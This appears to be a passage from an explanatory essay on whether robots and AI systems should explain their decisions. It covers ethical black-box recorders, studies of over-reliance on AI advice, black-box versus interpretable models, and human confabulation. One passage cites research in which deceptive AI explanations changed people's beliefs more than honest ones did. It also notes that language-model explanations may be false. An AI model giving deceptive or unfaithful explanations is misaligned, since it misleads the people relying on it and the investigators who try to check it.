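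An assessor can easily confirm that a robot answers when somebody asks why it stopped, but confirming that the answer is honest requires a counterfactual test. The standard's definition of transparency gives a reason to run that test, though a robot's rating could be based on the easier check alone.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight data recorder, it would continuously store what the sensors detected, what the robot did and relevant parts of its internal state. In 2022 they and their colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. The recorder can be a separate device or software, and it stores the robot's decisions along with sensor readings and movements. The group also staged mock robot accidents so that volunteers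 could practise investigating them.

A recorder of this kind mainly keeps a log, which somebody still has to interpret. It can also store reasons, as IEEE 7001 calls for at the higher levels for accident investigators. Reasons from a planner like R5's are evidence about the cause, but reasons composed by a language model are a record of the explanation the robot gave at the time, which may be false.

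In the forklift case, the camera images from the black box would show whether the colleague was visible. If so, investigators could run the same version of the software on those images to see whether it detected a person. If it did, but the forklift had not braked, that would point to a fault later in the system, such as a threshold or the connection to the brake. If the software missed the person, investigators could erase the boxes from the image and run the software again to find out whether the boxes had caused the miss. They could then explain the accident to the driver and show how they had tested the explanation.

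Investigators could not tell from one recording whether the training data were to blame. They would need the training data, or many similar images to show a pattern, and the manufacturer would have to supply either. They would also need access to the recorder. Air accident investigators have legal powers to obtain flight recorders, but the Machinery Regulation limits access to the records it requires to authorities checking compliance, and IEEE 7001 is voluntary.

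## Arguments for and against making machines explain themselves

European law assumes that people are better off when machines give reasons. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about this, partly because they have different listeners in mind. A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a corridor has a different decision to make from the engineer who will repair it that night:

| Listener | What they have to decide | What an explanation would have to tell them |
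|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Whether to step aside | What the machine will do next |
| Operator | Whether to rely on the machine or take over | Why it acted as it did, and when it would do so again |
| Engineer | What to repair | Which part of the system caused the behaviour |
| Investigator | What went wrong, and who could have prevented it | The cause, with a record that others can check |
| Person judged | Whether to accept a decision or contest it | Which data and rules led to it |

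Some of the objections apply only to unfaithful explanations, so engineers could answer them by making explanations more faithful, but others would apply even if every explanation named the real cause of the machine's behaviour.

### People ask when a robot fails them

A simple argument for explanations is that people want them. Han, Yanco and Phillips tested this in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations* with 366 people, who watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup that was just out of its reach. A companion analysis by Han and Yanco (2020), *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, reports 372 participants and describes the videos. Across six versions, the robot did nothing, turned its head to the cup, or looked at the cup and kept moving its arm towards it, and in half of them it also shook its head. Nobody told the participants that the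 cup was out of reach.

The researchers meant the movements to convey the problem, but they confused people. Participants read the headshake as disobedience and found the purpose of the arm movement unclear. Whichever version they had watched, they said that the robot should explain. Han and Yanco sorted their reasons, and these are some of the most common:

| Reason for wanting an explanation | Share of participants |
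|---|---|
| The robot had not done what they expected | 26.3% |
| To confirm that it would do the task, do it correctly or be able to do it | 22.0% |
| To understand the robot better | 14.3% |
| To fix the robot or get it fixed | 11.6% |
| To correct what they themselves had done | 5.6% |

Ngo (2024) studied similar failures in person, with a robot that picked up and placed blocks. The robot explained its failures with head movements, either alone or combined with arm gestures, projected images or speech. People preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations.

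All of these robots had just failed at something. In the collection of questions about household robots, where few robots failed, people rated why-questions as less important than most others. The evidence therefore supports having robots explain their failures, but not having them narrate everything they do.

Someone who wants to fix a robot or change a request needs the real cause of the robot's behaviour, not just any explanation. If the robot can't reach a cup but says the cup is too heavy, the person will empty it, and the robot still won't be able to reach it. People can like an explanation even when it doesn't give the real cause. Those who watched Frogger being played liked reasons that had no connection with the player's decisions.

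### Predicting a machine and finding its faults

People near a machine have to act on a guess about what it will do. Han, Allspaw and colleagues argue in *Towards A Robot Explanation System* that knowing why a robot did something can improve this guess, especially when its behaviour is hard to interpret. If both points are right, machines that work around people should explain themselves. The R5 experiments and the studies of CW-Net support the claim that explanations improve people's guesses, at least when the explanations come from the program making the decisions.

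Other explanations have helped people less. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which people received scores for how much each input mattered, or statements of what would have changed the output, and became no better at predicting the system. Buijsman replies that a real explanation, by most philosophical accounts, lets someone predict better, so these methods had not explained much and we can learn little from the experiments about the effects of understanding. The reply is reasonable, but it means that developers have to test a text on listeners and can't assume it will inform them just because it is worded as an explanation.

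A bystander may not need reasons, since an indicator light can show that a robot is about to turn left. The argument that explanations help people predict a robot is stronger for an operator who works beside it every day. An explanation such as "I stopped because something stood within 40 centimetres of my front" lets the operator predict that the robot will also stop for a bin, a shoe or a colleague. A light that comes on at each stop does not help the operator predict the next one.

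Explanations can also expose a fault before it does damage. A machine may do the right thing for the wrong reason, and its behaviour won't reveal this until conditions change. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which slowed cars on the highway because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. A tester who had driven only under a crescent moon would not have noticed the fault.

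Buijsman is less sure that knowing the cause makes a fault easier to repair, because engineers can often do little with a neural network except retrain it on different data. Even then, the cause helps them choose the data. For example, Anthropic's researchers knew to look for badly translated training examples because descriptions of Claude's activations had mentioned Russian. This mainly helps engineers and investigators, who have the time and access to test a stated cause. An unfaithful explanation could slow them down more than no explanation would, because they would search in the wrong place.

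### Reasons for the person judged

Someone refused a loan by a program has a different interest, which is to find any mistake in the decision. The program may have used wrong data or drawn a poor conclusion from correct data, and the applicant is often the only person with a motive to check. Seeing the data is enough to correct an old address, but as Buijsman points out, an applicant who accepts the facts and disputes what the lender inferred from them needs to know the inference.

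Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that applicants can use such reasons. An applicant who learns that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against them still doesn't know whether it justified a refusal. Robbins would give the explanation mainly to the person using the program, who has the expertise to accept or overrule its output. This works for a doctor reading a scan, but a lender's employee has less reason than the applicant to look for mistakes. Applicants can also take the reason to an adviser or a court, and they may know something the lender doesn't, such as that they have already repaid the debt. Robbins accepts that applicants should sometimes receive explanations for this purpose.

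*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems' outcomes instead. A counterfactual test can show an applicant that their street affected the decision, but it can't show why the street should matter, which the people who chose the program have to explain.

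Buijsman also collects arguments that don't depend on outcomes. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which includes presenting one's interests, planning around the rules and holding others to account. Seth Lazar argues that whoever uses AI to exercise power over people needs proper authority, even if the results are ideal. Both assume that people are entitled to take part in decisions about their lives, as well as to receive correct ones. This matters a great deal for decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences, but hardly at all for which corridor a robot takes.

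A company could publish its program's purpose, error rates and known biases without explaining individual decisions. Applicants could then object to the program as a whole. But a generally good program still makes mistakes, and applicants couldn't tell from this information whether their own rejection was one.

### More reliance without better judgement

Explanations may do harm by making people accept a machine's mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms.

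*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and the other half judged whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were right about 70 percent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The rest also read explanations by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

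The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). Much of the increase appeared to come from cases when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they slowed people's decisions.

A little arithmetic shows how reliance can rise while accuracy barely moves. Suppose the AI is right in a share *q* of cases. An explanation makes people follow its correct predictions *R* percentage points more often and its wrong ones *W* points more often. With only two possible answers,

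change in accuracy = *q* × *R* − (1 − *q*) × *W*

Suppose a machine's advice is right 70% of the time (*q* = 0.7), and an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow both its right and its wrong advice. Accuracy then rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, which an experiment could easily miss. If the rise in following wrong advice (*W*) is 12 points instead, the gain disappears. An explanation can therefore improve results just by making people follow a usually correct machine more often, without helping them recognise its mistakes.

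*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small improvement that may be of this kind. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

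In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent with the answer and 48.8 percent with the explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants. The explanation always came last, so practice may have added to their confidence, but practice seems unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from the explanation.

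The over-reliance in these experiments could occur even if the explanations accurately described the model's reasons. For example, a model might predict that a student will fail, with an explanation that correctly gives 12 absences as the reason for the prediction. A reader could find this convincing even if the student then passes. Making explanations more faithful therefore won't remove over-reliance by itself, although deception makes the problem worse. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

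Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easy to check. Buijsman describes an experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more than those who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse. Spatola's result may look better than Marusich's because a reader can check each step of a puzzle's solution, whereas a description of a student's absences can't establish that the student will fail. A safety driver can easily check a robotaxi's reason, because the driver can see that "approaching stopped vehicle" is false when the road is empty.

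Over-reliance is mainly a problem for operators and professionals who have to accept or reject a machine's output. It matters much less for an engineer who already knows that something went wrong, and an applicant who has just been refused is unlikely to trust the program too much.

### Explain the black box or replace it

A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow. One common way to explain it is to train a second, simpler model to imitate its decisions and read the reasons from the imitation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this kind of explanation can perpetuate bad practice and cause serious harm, and that developers should instead use models that people can understand from the start.

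If an imitation agreed with a lender's black box in 95 percent of 10,000 decisions, applicants in the other 500 cases would receive reasons for a decision the lender didn't make. Even where the two models agree, they may use different data. If the imitation agreed with the black box in every case and for the same reasons, the lender could use the imitation instead.

JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, uses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, to illustrate the problem. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and from this accused COMPAS of depending on race. But outsiders don't know whether race is one of its inputs, and it may instead use other data that correlate with race. This matters to defendants, who have to dispute the data behind a score in order to contest it. Even if COMPAS doesn't use race, its scores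 may be unfair, since a program can treat groups unequally without that input.

Critics of Rudin's proposal object that it could reduce accuracy. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) write in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that deep neural networks tend to outperform models that are easier to inspect. Buijsman, however, cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Whether there is a trade-off probably depends on the data. A lender's table contains named quantities, such as debt and income, but a camera image contains only pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a trolley from pixels.

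In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that a medical model's opacity is a problem if it could keep the model from working on new patients or keep doctors from making good decisions with it. By that standard, a hospital might accept a slightly less accurate model if its doctors can catch the model's mistakes.

Another reply is that explanations need not be fully faithful. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli acknowledges that researchers have often sacrificed completeness and even realism to make explanations understandable, and considers this broadly the right approach. Sacrificing completeness is easier to accept than sacrificing realism. An explanation that gives only one of a hundred factors can still identify something that affected the decision, but one that cites a factor with no effect gives the engineer nothing to repair and leads the defendant to dispute the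 wrong thing.

A robot can be partly interpretable. Engineers can let a neural network steer and put a simple program, like the corridor robot's stopping program, between it and the wheels. The robot can then explain its emergency stops exactly, even if nobody can explain its steering. Rudin's argument is a good reason to use such simple programs for the most dangerous decisions. It is not an objection to explanations that come from the program making the decision, or to testing a black box by changing its inputs.

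### Judge machines by their results

Some philosophers think a sufficiently reliable machine need not explain itself. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work. If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic program because that program can explain its diagnoses, some patients' diseases will go undetected. This objection applies even when the explanations are faithful, because people still give up accuracy to get them.

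Maya Krishnan made a related case in 2020. As Buijsman summarises it, Krishnan considers three problems that explanations are supposed to solve. The first is that decision-makers need justification for believing an output, which Krishnan says a reliable process provides. The second is discrimination, which analysts can detect by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is how people should combine their own judgement with a machine's, and Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the machine considered.

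The answer on discrimination is strong, because comparing acceptance rates can reveal a bias that wouldn't appear in any single explanation. But an applicant can't learn from group statistics whether their own refusal was a mistake. The suggestion about combining judgements has done badly in experiments, where people who saw which features mattered made little or no better use of the machine.

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate machine doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people make the final choice. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86 percent accurate. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for people without the AI, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters.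 Those with an 85-percent-accurate AI chose worse than those with a 75-percent-accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. These results show that people and machines need to be tested together, but they don't show that explanations would solve either problem. Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes favours using an opaque machine if it leads to better final decisions despite these problems.

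Testing outcomes is also slow when failures are rare. If a fault causes one dangerous event per 100,000 kilometres on average, a fleet has to drive about 300,000 kilometres for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The fleet would have to start again after a software update. A faithful explanation of an ordinary drive might reveal the fault much earlier, but only outcomes can show how often the fault matters.

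Robbins shares much of the outcome view, but he argues that decisions need explaining when they can harm people, whoever or whatever makes them. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance. He doesn't think a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest needs to give reasons. It detects 93 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average.

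Robbins argues that this program can't make anything worse, because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. But he also notes the concern that operators may stop suspecting cardiac arrest when the program gives no alert. He also regards a program that classifies moles as low-risk, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy. But a false negative could leave a cancer untreated. Explanations may not help with either danger, but both examples show how hard it is to establish that a decision is harmless.

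He then argues that requiring explanations would make machine learning pointless. To judge a machine's reasons, somebody has to know which reasons are acceptable, and anyone who knows that could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead.

The argument works fairly well for loans, where a lender could list the relevant facts. It fails for most robots, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than writing a program that uses only good ones. An engineer knows that a dark floor is a bad reason to stop, but can't write rules for recognising every trolley, person and open door in a camera image. A network that gives faithful reasons would be very useful to such an engineer.

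Buijsman proposes to avoid the conflict by keeping the AI from producing anything close to the final decision, so that a person can explain that decision without referring to the AI. For instance, the AI could point a loan officer to missing documents and leave the assessment to the officer. This division of work is possible in a bank but not in a car that has to brake within a second.

### People misreport their own reasons too

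People are not good at explaining themselves either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as the reason.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied how people explain their own choices. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. These reasons differed little from the ones people gave for their real choices.

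Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding more of machines than of people may be a double standard. People accept a judge's or a lender's reasons even though these don't reveal the mental process behind the decision and may be invented afterwards. In their example, a well-groomed loan applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one, but a credit officer would be unlikely to give grooming as a reason. They argue that if such reasons are good enough from people, similar reasons should be good enough from machines. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that the double standard arises partly because people mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

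Zerilli and colleagues object to requiring an account of a machine's inner workings when a short reason in terms of beliefs and goals would serve people better. They don't oppose a right to explanation itself. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people don't ask about her neurons. Similarly, if a bystander asks why a robot stopped, "to avoid hitting something" is a better answer than a list of laser distances.

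This is a good argument for short explanations, but not for false ones. "To avoid hitting something" is short, and an engineer can still test it by removing the obstacle. There is also reason to expect more from machines than from people, because machines are easier to test. An engineer can copy a program and rerun the same case a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which nobody can do with a judge. A single program may also make decisions about every customer of a bank, so one hidden fault can affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice.

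Institutions also have safeguards against human opacity. Courts allow appeals, and organisations often give important decisions to committees. Buijsman adds that a person's explanation can be useful even if it is imperfect, because others can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision. A machine's stated reasons can be useful in the same way, though they don't show an engineer what to repair.

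Accident investigators in particular need explanations that cover more than a machine's beliefs and goals. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A control program had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Saying that the program believed the nose was too high and wanted to lower it would help a passenger understand what happened. But it would leave out the program's dependence on a single sensor, which engineers had to know about to prevent another crash.

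### Seeing a mind in the machine

A robot that talks about its reasons may lead people to think it has a mind. They may then expect abilities it doesn't have, or blame the robot for something its manufacturer did. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could have this effect, because the wording causes it.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations people expect from robots by the mental capacities they imply. "Want" and "need" mark a desire, and references to seeing or hearing imply human senses. In one example, a robot says it hung up the washing instead of using the tumble dryer "to save money". This explanation contains none of those words, but it still implies that the robot compared two options and chose one.

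People can see a mind in a robot even when it is silent. When Han and Yanco's robot shook its head without speaking, people thought it was disobeying them. Saying "The cup is out of my reach" would have corrected that impression. For bystanders and new users, who know little else about the robot, a plain statement of a physical cause seems safer than silence or talk of feelings. An engineer who knows the program is much less likely to mistake "I want" for evidence of a mind.

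### Secrets and cheating

A robot's narration can be accurate and still reveal too much. For example, a delivery robot breaks a confidence if it explains that it is late because it stopped at the clinic to collect somebody's medicine. For companies' trade secrets, European law lets a court or authority review the information first and decide what to disclose. A robot can similarly limit what it discloses by telling the person at the door only that an earlier delivery took longer than planned, and keeping the details for the operator.

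People can also use explanations to cheat. CNTI's *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency* mentions the risk of political or commercial manipulation when discussing transparency rules for online platforms. Credit card fraud is a clearer case. If a bank explains that it blocked a card because of a purchase over €500 in a foreign country, a thief will spend €490 next time. Robbins argues that a fraud detector needs no explanation anyway, since the customer can confirm the purchase.

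The danger of cheating depends on what people can change. If an applicant learns that debt lowered their score and pays it off, they become a better risk and the lender loses nothing. But an applicant who learns that living on certain streets raises the score could give a relative's address without becoming any more likely to repay. A lender that fears this kind of cheating may be using a poor measure of whether people repay. Cheating is a minor concern for a robot in a corridor, because people can find out how to stop it by standing in its way, even if it explains nothing.

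Explaining why a bank's program blocked a card can help thieves avoid being blocked. Unlike most objections to explanations, this one becomes stronger as the explanations become more faithful, because a made-up reason doesn't help a thief. Banks therefore have reason to withhold the exact rule from customers, but not from an auditor who needs it to check whether the program blocks honest people's cards.
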